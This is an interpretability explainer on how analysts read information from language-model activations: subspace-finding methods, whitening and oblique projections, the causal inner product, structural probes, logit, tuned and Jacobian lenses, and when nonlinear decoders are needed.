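| Previous token | 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Subject's position | 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Subject's position | 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Subject's name | 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Starting year | 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Average of all three versions | | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

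For the previous token, patching one 64-dimensional subspace had an effect of 3.60, and the next largest effect was 0.03. In layer 8, however, the autoencoder clusters concentrated the undivided effects better than NDM did, for both the subject's position and its name. NDM leads overall in that layer only with the corrections for size and variance.

The average of 0.71 also somewhat overstates how well the method performs. Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings, with averages from 0.52 to 0.71, and chose the best using the same five tests. They chose the baseline's settings in the same way. The same settings gave 0.61 when the activations were collected on OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, instead of the more varied MiniPile.

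### Context and stored knowledge in larger models

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, which have roughly 2 billion parameters. The prompts contained a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a question about which prize he won. A model can copy "Literature" from the context or answer "Physics" from what it learned in training. Qwen gave the context answer about 60% of the time.

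To disable stored knowledge, they replaced both mentions of Planck with an invented name. To disable copying, they replaced only the first mention, so that the name in the question no longer matched anything earlier. They then patched activations from these altered prompts into runs on the original prompt, one subspace at a time and at every token position.

In Qwen's layer 11, patching a 256-dimensional subspace from the prompt with two invented names made the model give the context answer every time. Patching it from the other altered prompt did not change the rate of stored answers. A separate 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying from context. Gemma had similarly selective subspaces, whereas subspaces from PCA and random rotations usually affected both kinds of answer.

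Nobody has traced these mechanisms in detail, so Huang and Hahn claim only that different subspaces are involved in the two kinds of answer. A subspace that affects copying might contain the copied fact, or it might instead signal that a name has occurred before. As with GPT-2, they selected the settings that gave the best results.

### Reading a subspace from its inputs

Patching an unlabelled subspace shows that it affects an answer, but not what else it represents. InversionView, introduced by Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, addresses this by finding other inputs that produce nearly the same activation. For an activation z, it looks for the set

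{x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε},

where f(x) is the activation for input x, D is a measure of distance and ε is a threshold that the analyst chooses. Whatever the inputs in this set have in common is the information that the activation represents. Whatever varies among them is information it has lost or represents only faintly.

There are too many possible inputs to test, so Huang and colleagues trained a second network to generate candidates from z. They ran each candidate through the original model to measure how far its activation was from z. In a small transformer trained to count letters, an activation for a string with three g's was initially close to activations for strings with four. After the next MLP layer, only strings with three g's were within the distance threshold. One layer later, strings with other letters in place of g were also within it, so the activation still represented the count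 but had largely lost the letter.

In a large model, an input may have to match in many ways at once to give a similar activation. Huang and Hahn avoid this by comparing projected activations instead. They searched about 1.2 million stored GPT-2 activations for those whose projection onto a subspace had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with the projection of interest. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths.)

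One of Huang and Hahn's examples is the word "a" following "under", at about position 118 of a text about software licences. In one subspace of layer 4, the matching activations all came from the word "a". In another, they came from various words that followed "under". In a third, they came from words at about position 118, and in a fourth, from texts about licences or permission. When Huang and Hahn searched for matches to neighbouring words instead, each subspace represented the same kind of information.

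Two of the 11 subspaces in layer 4 had no obvious interpretation, and another represented repeated words in some contexts and the current word in others. Sometimes the researchers had to lower the cosine similarity threshold to 0.7 to find enough matches. In layer 8, the subspace that mattered most for the subject's position was also hard to interpret, because nearly all its activations point in a similar direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it barely distinguishes them.

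### Structure that comes from the data

A more general objection to finding subspaces from activations alone is that the structure may come from the data and play no part in the network's computation. Suppose a network receives people's heights and shoe sizes and uses the two numbers separately. Tall people tend to have large feet, so the activations will form a narrow band. PCA will find the band, and NDM may merge height and shoe size into one block because they share so much information. This can happen even if the network never learned the relationship. Huang and Hahn anticipate the problem, noting that NDM might merge a city's country and continent because the country largely determines the continent.

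NDM can also separate variables that the network uses only together. In the earlier example, two neurons compute whether x and y match. If x and y vary independently, NDM should give each its own subspace, even though the next step uses only whether they are equal.

Activations can also contain by-products of computation that later layers don't use. A layer might use ten neurons to approximate x², and the next layer might read only the one weighted sum that gives the answer. The ten activations also vary in other directions, and the useful direction can't be identified from their distribution alone, so the analyst has to look at the next layer's weights.

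Defenders of activation methods can reply that activations are a sensible place to start because they contain everything the later layers have to work with. A description may also be useful even if the network divides things up differently. For example, it helps to know that a model represents red squares, whether later layers use "red" and "square" separately or only in combination. But a list of the activation's individual entries contains all the same information, and hardly anyone can understand it. If we have to study the later layers to choose a better description, the activations alone are not enough.

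Patching also tests how a subspace affects later layers. The GPT-2 results are good evidence that some of the subspaces NDM found are more than patterns in the text, because changing them changes the model's answers as expected from the known mechanisms. But this evidence covers only a few pieces of information in four layers, and researchers dispute how far to trust subspace patching. A 64-dimensional subspace can pass the test even when later layers use only a few of its dimensions. In the matching example, patching x would change the output even though the network never uses x by itself. GPT-2 was the same in both cases, so the lower scores with OpenWebText suggest that the subspaces depend partly on the choice of text.

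Other methods use the network's computation to choose the directions. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) modifies PCA to account for how the output responds to each activation, so it can ignore high-variance directions that don't affect the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to neurons' contributions to the output instead of to their activations.

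Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which reads the activation along one direction and writes along another. Training favours decompositions in which each input needs only a few pieces, and checks that the output is preserved when an adversary chooses which of the other pieces to remove. They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, and used the pieces they found to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

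## Which linear changes of coordinates must come before a projection?

For an unrestricted linear probe, none of them must. Suppose we multiply every activation h by an invertible matrix A. A probe with weights w on the old activations has an exact counterpart on the new ones, with weights A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A:

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = w·h.

If a linear probe can decode a concept before the change, another can decode it equally well afterwards. (Training may still go better in one set of coordinates, for instance if it penalises large weights.)

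Orthogonal projection depends on which directions are perpendicular, and most linear changes of coordinates alter angles. If we multiply activations by an invertible matrix A, apply an orthogonal projection P and then multiply by A⁻¹, the combined operation A⁻¹PA usually discards different information than P alone does. The choice of coordinates therefore affects what a projection discards. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, two perpendicular concept directions stay perpendicular after a rotation, but not after every invertible linear change.

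### Reading a feature and adding it

Suppose a two-dimensional activation is the sum of two features with strengths z₁ and z₂:

h = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂, with f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.8, 0.6).

Both directions have length 1. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, the activation is (0.8, 0.6). Projecting it onto f₁ gives 0.8, although feature 1 is absent.

To read the features correctly, put their directions into the columns of a matrix F, so that h = Fz. Then z = F⁻¹h. Writing matrices row by row, with a semicolon between rows,

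F = [1, 0.8; 0, 0.6] and F⁻¹ = [1, −4/3; 0, 5/3].

Each row of F⁻¹ reads one feature. The first row, r₁ = (1, −4/3), gives 1 for f₁ and 0.8 − (4/3) × 0.6 = 0 for f₂. The second row, r₂ = (0, 5/3), gives 0 for f₁ and 1 for f₂.

Reading vectors are poor directions for adding a feature, though. Adding f₁ to an activation raises the reading of feature 1 by 1 and doesn't change the reading of feature 2. Adding r₁ instead raises the first reading by 2.78 and lowers the second by 2.22. A vector for reading one feature must be perpendicular to the other features' directions, and a vector for adding one must be perpendicular to the other features' reading vectors. The same direction works for both reading and adding, for every feature, only if the features' directions are perpendicular to each other.

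Correct readings are noisier than plain projections. The vector r₁ has length 5/3, so if each entry of the activation contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the reading has a standard deviation of 1.67, compared with 1 for a plain projection onto f₁. If the two features were 5° apart, the exact reading vector would multiply the noise by more than 11, and an analyst might do better to accept some interference.

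### More features than dimensions

If we add a third feature with direction f₃ = (0, 1), r₁ reads it as −4/3. An exact reading vector for feature 1 would have to be perpendicular to both f₂ and f₃, but those span the plane, so only the zero vector qualifies. When features outnumber dimensions, F has no inverse, and no set of linear readouts can be exact for every combination of strengths.

Readouts can still be nearly exact if few features are active at once. Suppose the directions have length 1, any two of them have a dot product smaller than μ in size, at most s features are active, and no strength exceeds 1. Garg and colleagues show that reading each feature with its own direction then gives an error below sμ. In a space with many dimensions, μ can be small even for very many features.

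Garg and colleagues also construct an arrangement in which one long vector is added to every feature's writing vector and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every reading vector. The writing directions of different features are then almost parallel, and each feature's reading direction is almost perpendicular to its own writing direction. Linear readout still works because each reading vector remains nearly perpendicular to the other features' writing vectors. The angle between two features' writing directions therefore does not by itself show whether they interfere. This arrangement is impossible if all the reading and writing vectors must have a length close to 1, in which case each feature's two directions nearly coincide. Garg and colleagues suggest that the separate encoder and decoder weights a sparse autoencoder learns for each feature correspond to its reading and writing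 directions, so neither set is the "true" one.

An analyst can also work out which few features are active and then invert only their directions. If only features 1 and 2 are active, r₁ is correct again. But the active features differ between inputs, so the readout as a whole is no longer linear.

### Centring, rotation, whitening and oblique projection

Centring subtracts the average activation from every activation. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), changes the similarity to −1. A probe with a constant term needs no centring, because the constant can account for the average. Centring matters for methods without a constant term, such as comparing cosine similarities. Centring can mislead because the average depends on the dataset. If singular subjects have the coordinate −1 and plural ones 1, and 90% of the subjects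 are plural, the average is 0.8. The centred coordinates are −1.8 and 0.2, so the plural signal looks weaker than the singular one even though the network represents them symmetrically. An analyst who puts a centred projection back into the network must also add back the average, which later layers may rely on.

Rotation preserves lengths and angles. It can line up a subspace with a block of coordinates, as in neighbor distance minimization, and researchers also learn rotations that match such blocks to the variables of an algorithm. But rotation can't correct a false reading caused by overlapping directions. The features f₁ and f₂, for example, stay 37° apart however we rotate the plane.

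Whitening does change angles. It centres the activations and multiplies them by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, so that they have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. If z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, then Σ = FFᵀ, and whitening makes the two feature directions perpendicular. Projecting onto the whitened f₁ is then the same as reading the centred activations with

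Σ⁻¹f₁ = (1, −4/3),

which is r₁. An analyst who knows f₁ and has plenty of unlabelled activations can therefore find the correct reading vector without knowing f₂.

But this depends on the features being uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.5, the vector Σ⁻¹f₁ gives a false reading of −0.67 when only feature 2 is present. Fitting a regression to labelled values of feature 1 would avoid this error. Whitening also magnifies directions with little variance. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 grows a hundredfold, and most of its variation may be noise, so analysts often add a small constant to the variances first. Whitening doesn't pick out any particular direction either, because whitened data stay white after any rotation. LEACE, a method for erasing a concept, uses whitening to find the smallest change that prevents linear probes from detecting the concept.

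An oblique projection makes the correction without changing the coordinates of the activation itself. The matrix f₁r₁ᵀ reads feature 1 with r₁ and writes the result along f₁. If both features are present at strength 1, the activation is (1.8, 0.6). Orthogonal projection onto f₁ gives (1.8, 0), which includes part of feature 2, while the oblique projection gives (1, 0). For larger subspaces the formula is

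U(VᵀU)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where the columns of U span the subspace to keep and the columns of V are perpendicular to everything the projection should discard. The analyst has to know what to discard, and a mistake can be costly because an oblique projection can make a vector longer. In this example it turns (0, 1), which has length 1, into (−4/3, 0).

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch proposed choosing coordinates with a causal inner product, a way of measuring lengths and angles that makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other, as a word's gender and its language can.

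The network's predictions can't settle which measure is right. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a change of coordinates for the final layer's context vectors λ(x) and word vectors γ(y) that leaves every prediction the same:

g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀) and ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x).

Here A is any invertible matrix and γ₀ any constant vector, which shifts the scores of all words equally.

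Park and colleagues therefore also assume that the values of separable concepts vary independently when a word is drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leads them to use the inverse covariance of the word vectors as the inner product, which amounts to whitening the word vectors with A = Cov(γ)^(−1/2).

The causal inner product connects reading a concept with writing it. Let γ̄ be the direction from "king" to "queen", which reads gender from the final context vector. The matching direction for writing gender is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄. Adding it raises the score of "queen" relative to "king". If gender and language are perpendicular under the causal inner product, adding it doesn't change the score of a French word relative to its English translation. In the whitened coordinates, the reading and writing directions are the same vector. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language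 models, credits the causal inner product with unifying the geometry of probing and steering.

Park and colleagues found linear representations of gender, translation, plurality and country–capital pairs in Llama 2 7B, but not of the relation between parts and wholes. Separable concepts were close to perpendicular. But Lee and colleagues point out that random vectors are also nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces. They cite work by Golechha and colleagues (2024) in which whitening made random vectors nearly perpendicular without any causal separability. Nearly right angles between unrelated concepts would therefore be unremarkable. Testing whether adding a direction changes only the intended concept is more informative. The measure also comes from the word vectors at the output, so it doesn't determine the right coordinates for earlier layers.

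### The structural probe

Sometimes the information of interest is a relation between activations. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog chased a cat", "the" is one link from "dog" and three from "cat". Hewitt and Manning learned a matrix B that makes squared distances between word activations match these numbers of links:

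d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j.

The distance is squared because ordinary distances can't match the number of links between words in every tree. Suppose a word has three dependents. Each is one link from that word and two links from the others. With ordinary distances, the word would have to lie halfway between every pair of its dependents, which is impossible. With squared distances, we can give each link in the tree its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and place each word at the sum of the vectors for the links that lead to it from the root. The difference between two words' positions then contains the vector for each link on the path between them once, with a plus or minus sign, so its squared length is the number of links on the path.

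The matrix B combines a projection with a change of coordinates. It discards everything outside one subspace and stretches what remains. Hewitt and Manning found that using more than about 64 dimensions brought little improvement in BERT.

The probe's score is the share of correct links in a tree built from its predicted distances. The best layer of the larger BERT model reached about 82%. Linking each word to its neighbour gave 49%, so word order alone explained part of the score. In a more demanding control, word vectors passed through a recurrent network with random weights, and the probe recovered about 60% of the links from that network's activations. BERT's lead over this control is better evidence than its lead over the neighbour baseline that its training added syntactic structure.

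Even that lead may not be entirely due to syntax. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) replaced the words in sentences with invented ones that kept the grammatical form, then tested the structural probe and one other on the results. All the scores fell, and for one probe BERT's lead over the baselines shrank by 53%. The probes had evidently relied partly on what words mean, for example that dogs are more likely to chase than to be chased.

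The choice of squared distance also affects the score. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay et al., 2020) compared the structural probe with an ordinary parser that used an equally simple linear map. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, including 11.1 percentage points more in English, but the structural probe did better on a second measure.

### Reading activations as words

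A language model scores the next token by applying the word vectors in its output matrix W_U to the last layer's activation. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses the same vectors to read an earlier activation. It normalises the activation, multiplies it by W_U and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The method assumes that earlier layers use the same coordinates as the last one.

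The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues (2023), does not rely on that assumption. For each layer ℓ, it applies the output matrix to A_ℓh + b_ℓ, which is an affine map of h (a linear map plus a constant). Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final output.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead derive the matrix from the network. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a very small change in one vector changes another. They calculate how changes to an activation h at position t affect the final residual stream at the same position and at every later one, and average the results:

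J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over t, t′ ≥ t and 1,000 texts.

The lens then scores tokens with W_U norm(J_ℓh), where norm is the model's final normalisation step. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The three lenses produce different readings. On one prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also found "Mars", but gave meaningless fragments in earlier layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, before the model had computed the answer, because it is trained to predict the output from any available clue. In the first third of the network, nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network,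 but the best at showing known intermediate concepts on all six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues tried.

Because the Jacobian lens averages over texts, the effects of a direction that pushes the model towards "yes" in half the texts and towards "no" in the other half would largely cancel out. Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the method favours directions along which small changes grow through the later layers in a consistent way. The lens also reads whole activations with a matrix derived from small changes, which causes a bias that Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*.

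Another limitation is that the J-lens has only one vector per token, so it shows "blackmail" as the fragment "black". For longer words, Gurnee and colleagues average the activations at the ends of passages that lead up to a word w. Calling this average μ_w, they calculate

(Σ + cI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ and Σ are the average and covariance over all the passages, I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant. This is centring followed by multiplication by the inverse covariance, as in the two-feature example. If activations were normally distributed and c were zero, the result would be proportional to the average gradient of the probability that w comes next, which is close to what the J-lens measures. Real activations aren't normally distributed, and this version sometimes jumps ahead to the answer as the tuned lens does.

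### The J-space

The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the J-lens vectors. They outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream and in most layers span all of it, so projecting onto their span would discard nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive coefficients.

Despite its name, the J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of J-lens vectors, and not a subspace. Suppose the J-lens vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1) and we allowed only one at a time. Both vectors would belong to the J-space, but their sum, (1, 1), would not. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this union, which Gurnee and colleagues approximate with a search algorithm. This approach chooses the active features first, so no single matrix can compute the component.

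The J-space component accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the activations but strongly affects what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues prompted the model to think of an item from a category and name it. They then tried to replace the item with another by swapping either the J-space component of each concept's activation vector or the remainder, scaled to the same size. The J-space component held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

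Other swaps changed intermediate steps of reasoning. The model normally completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", but swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer to "6". On 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

To make a swap, Gurnee and colleagues make the two J-lens vectors the columns of a matrix V and calculate the coordinates V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix isn't square. They then exchange the two coordinates and leave the part of h perpendicular to the vectors' plane unchanged. With f₁ and f₂ as the columns, the procedure correctly turns (0.8, 0.6) into (1, 0). It corrects for the overlap between the two chosen vectors but not for their overlap with thousands of others.

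J-lens vectors are also reading vectors, but Gurnee and colleagues use them for writing too. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that, to first order, adding a J-lens vector is the steepest way to raise its token's score on average. The steepest direction is the one with the greatest effect for a given length, so it depends on how we measure length. The success of the swaps suggests that the ordinary measure of length works reasonably well here, but doesn't show that it is the best one.

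Information in the J-space may also exist elsewhere in the network. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space acts as a workspace for reporting and flexible reasoning, while routine processing can use the same information in another form.

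Swaps of number words often failed, and the J-lens vectors for those words were only weakly active to begin with. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors of the number words.

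## When does information need a nonlinear transformation?

Unlike a linear change of coordinates, a nonlinear transformation can help even an unrestricted linear probe. It sometimes makes a concept readable with a single threshold when no weighted sum of the original activations reveals it. To interpret such a result, an analyst needs to know whether the transformation itself could have supplied the information.

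### The data-processing inequality

Let C be a concept, H an activation and T = f(H) the result of applying a transformation f to it. The data-processing inequality states that if the analyst fixes f in advance,

I(C; T) ≤ I(C; H),

where I(C; H) is the mutual information between the concept and the activation. This holds because f receives nothing except the activation. If a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject produce the same activation, they also produce the same T. An invertible transformation preserves all the information, and other transformations may lose some.

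The function f must be chosen in advance because an analyst who chose it after seeing the labels of the test inputs could build the answers into it. Fitting a probe on one set of inputs and testing it on another avoids this, as long as the probe receives only the activations and not the text.

The inequality also applies to the network's own layers. In a transformer, the vectors for all the tokens at one layer determine the vectors at the next, so the later layer can't contain more information about the input. (A single token's vector can gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens.) The text already contains everything a network could compute from it, such as whether the subject is plural, but how easily a simple reader can extract that information changes from layer to layer.

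### Exclusive-or

In the earlier example, the entries x and y are each 1 or −1. Here we assume all four combinations are equally likely. The label is whether the entries match, which is the negation of the logical function exclusive-or. It equals the product xy, which is 1 for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 for (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Suppose some weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b gave a positive score to both matching points and a negative score to the other two. Adding the scores of the matching points gives

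(w₁ + w₂ + b) + (−w₁ − w₂ + b) = 2b > 0,

while adding the scores of the other two gives

(w₁ − w₂ + b) + (−w₁ + w₂ + b) = 2b < 0.

The two conditions can't both be true, so no threshold on a linear projection separates the classes. A threshold can classify at most three of the four points correctly. Linear regression does worse, predicting zero for every point because the label is uncorrelated with both x and y.

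One simple remedy is to add the product as a third coordinate, which gives (x, y, xy), and put a threshold on that coordinate. Another is to project onto the direction (1, 1)/√2 and take the absolute value. The projection is √2 or −√2 for the matching points and 0 for the others. Apart from a factor of √2, the two ReLU neurons in the earlier example compute this absolute value.

The table shows how much information each version carries.

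| Version of the activation | Total information | Information about the match | Best accuracy with one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | 2 bits | 1 bit | 75% |
| x alone | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
| Projection onto (1, 1)/√2 | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 75% |
| Absolute value of that projection | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |

The absolute value makes the match readable by discarding whether both entries were positive or both negative, and it adds no information. The choice of projection matters, though, because projecting onto the x-axis destroys all the information about the match, and no later transformation can recover it.

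### Weekdays on a circle

Some concepts that appear to need a nonlinear transformation only need another dimension. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent the days of the week in order around a circle. Put Monday at (1, 0) and the day k days later at

(cos(360°k/7), sin(360°k/7)).

The first axis gives days k and 7 − k the same value: 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. On the second axis all seven values differ, but Monday is in the middle at 0, so no single threshold separates Monday from the other days.

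Each day has its own linear readout in the plane. The dot product with Wednesday's vector is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday. An analyst can project onto the plane, calculate the dot product with each of the seven days' vectors, and choose the day with the highest. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) accordingly describes the features that Engels and colleagues found as linear but irreducibly multi-dimensional.

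The circle does cause problems for methods that move activations in straight lines. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 units from the centre, where all seven scores are close to zero. Adding a fixed vector also can't move every day three places forward. The vector that takes Monday to Thursday would take Thursday to a point almost three times as far from the centre as any day. The shift requires a rotation of the plane, which is still a linear operation.

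Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved and straight paths between activations in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points on the way from one day to another. Along the curve, the model's most likely answer passed through the days in between. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

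The curve also matched the model's uncertainty better than straight lines did. When the right answer is Friday, the model gives most of the remaining probability to nearby days, so its output probabilities also form a loop. Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along this loop, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances. For questions about people's ages, whose answers lie along an open curve, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36. These results show that the model's activations occupy a curved part of the space and that leaving it has consequences. They don't show that reading the day requires more than a linear subspace, because the curve lies inside one.

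### Positions stored by magnitude

Csordás and colleagues (2024) found an encoding that a linear readout cannot decode. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. Geiger and colleagues explain that each symbol had its own direction in the networks' activations, and its position in the sequence determined the order of magnitude of its vector.

For example, suppose there are two symbols with perpendicular directions **a** and **b**, and that the three positions in a sequence have weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, a then becomes

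1**a** + 0.1**b** + 0.01**a** = 1.01**a** + 0.1**b**.

The digits of the first coordinate, 1.01, show that a occupies positions 1 and 3. A threshold on this coordinate can read the first symbol, because the coordinate is at least 1 when that symbol is a and at most 0.11 when it is b. But the second symbol is b at 0.00 and 0.01, a at 0.10 and 0.11, b at 1.00 and 1.01, and a at 1.10 and 1.11, so one threshold can't separate a from b. The other coordinate doesn't help, because it always equals 1.11 minus the first.

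A nonlinear procedure can read the whole sequence by repeatedly identifying a symbol and subtracting its contribution. This is like peeling off layers, which is why Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations. In (1.01, 0.1), the first coordinate is larger, so the first symbol is a. Subtracting 1**a** leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the second symbol is b. Subtracting 0.1**b** leaves (0.01, 0), so the third is a. The procedure is nonlinear because each subtraction depends on which symbol was just identified.

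This code stores all three symbols in the plane of **a** and **b**, with no separate subspace for each position, so patching that plane replaces the whole sequence. Changing only the second symbol from a to b requires adding a vector of exactly the right length, 0.1**b** − 0.1**a**. The code is also fragile, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would obscure the third symbol while barely affecting the first.

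### Othello and the choice of labels

In Othello-GPT, reading the board from the activations seemed to require a nonlinear probe because of how the squares were labelled. Li and colleagues (2023) trained this small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white pieces. The network learned to predict legal moves without ever receiving a picture of the board. Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and small nonlinear probes did well, so the network appeared to represent the board nonlinearly.

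Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each occupied square "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes worked well with these labels.

The two sets of labels differ by an exclusive-or. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the piece, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

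colour = m × t.

If the activations contain m and t along separate directions, linear probes can read both of them but not their product, which is the colour. A linear probe can therefore read "mine" and "yours" from these activations, but reading black and white takes a nonlinear one. A linear probe can also read black and white if an analyst uses only positions where black is about to move, because t is always 1 there and the colour equals m.

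Describing the board as "mine" and "yours" suits the task because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players. As this example shows, whether a concept is linear depends on how the analyst defines it. If a linear probe fails, that may be a reason to look for better labels before trying a more flexible decoder.

### Untangling across layers

Later layers can also perform the nonlinear transformation themselves. This idea predates language models. DiCarlo and Cox (2007) described object recognition in the brain as "untangling". If each light receptor in the eye supplies one coordinate, every image is a point in a very high-dimensional space. As an object turns or moves, its point traces out a curved surface, and the surfaces of different objects are so tangled that no flat boundary separates them. DiCarlo and Cox proposed that successive visual areas flatten and separate these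 surfaces until a weighted sum of neural activity can identify the object. By the data-processing inequality, the later areas have no more information about the image than the eye supplied.

An MLP layer in a transformer can do the same for the exclusive-or. Suppose the residual stream enters the layer as (x, y, 0). The layer computes xy by subtracting 1 from the combined output of the same two ReLU neurons, then adds it to the third entry, so the stream leaves as (x, y, xy). Reading whether x and y match takes a nonlinear probe before the layer, but only a projection onto the third axis after it.

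Geiger and colleagues describe a network that seems to have learned to do something like this. The network had to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for example whether both pairs match. One algorithm for this checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. In earlier work, Geiger and his co-authors could not assign these two results to separate groups of neurons, but they could assign them to separate parts of a hidden layer after rotating it. The network had apparently compared the objects nonlinearly and written the result in linear form.

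Researchers often take linear readability as a sign that later parts of a brain or network can use the information. Some neuroscientists think this criterion is too strict, and others think it is too permissive. The exclusive-or example supports the view that it is too strict, because the layer used the match before any linear probe could read it.

Evidence that language models untangle answers in this way is harder to interpret. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compared the logit lens with a nonlinear probe at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. The probe passed an activation through a small MLP before applying the model's output matrix. On prompts with a sequence to continue, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", the probe found the right token 91% of the time at layer 5, while the logit lens scored zero until layer 18.

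Billa attributes gaps like this to nonlinear encoding. But the logit lens uses fixed weights, so it also fails when the information lies along directions that the output matrix doesn't read. A logistic regression probe, which is linear but learns its own weights, was over 93% accurate at every layer. Its task may have been easier than finding one token among roughly 256,000, but its success suggests that at least part of the gap comes from the choice of directions. The gap was also absent for analogies and for changes to a word, such as forming its plural, where the logit lens began to succeed slightly before the nonlinear probe passed 50%.

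To show that a code is nonlinear, an analyst needs to compare the nonlinear probe with the best linear probe. A nonlinear probe could outperform a vocabulary lens because it is more flexible or just because its directions are learned.

### Three decoders and 72 cases

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a larger comparison. It covers 12 tasks, such as giving a country's capital, a noun's plural or a word's first letter. The six models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, for a total of 72 model-task pairs.

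Nadaf gave the models prompts without worked examples and tried to read the correct answer from the activation at the last token, using three decoders: the logit lens, a restricted tuned lens that could only rescale and shift each entry of the activation, and an MLP with 1,024 hidden units. A decoder succeeded if, at its best layer, the correct token was among its ten highest-scoring tokens for at least 10% of the prompts.

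The logit lens could read 61 of the 72 pairs. The tuned lens could read one more, only the nonlinear probe could read another five, and none of the three could read the remaining five. The five that needed the nonlinear probe were capital cities in two models, and category names (such as "animal" for "dog"), first letters and capitalisation in one model each.

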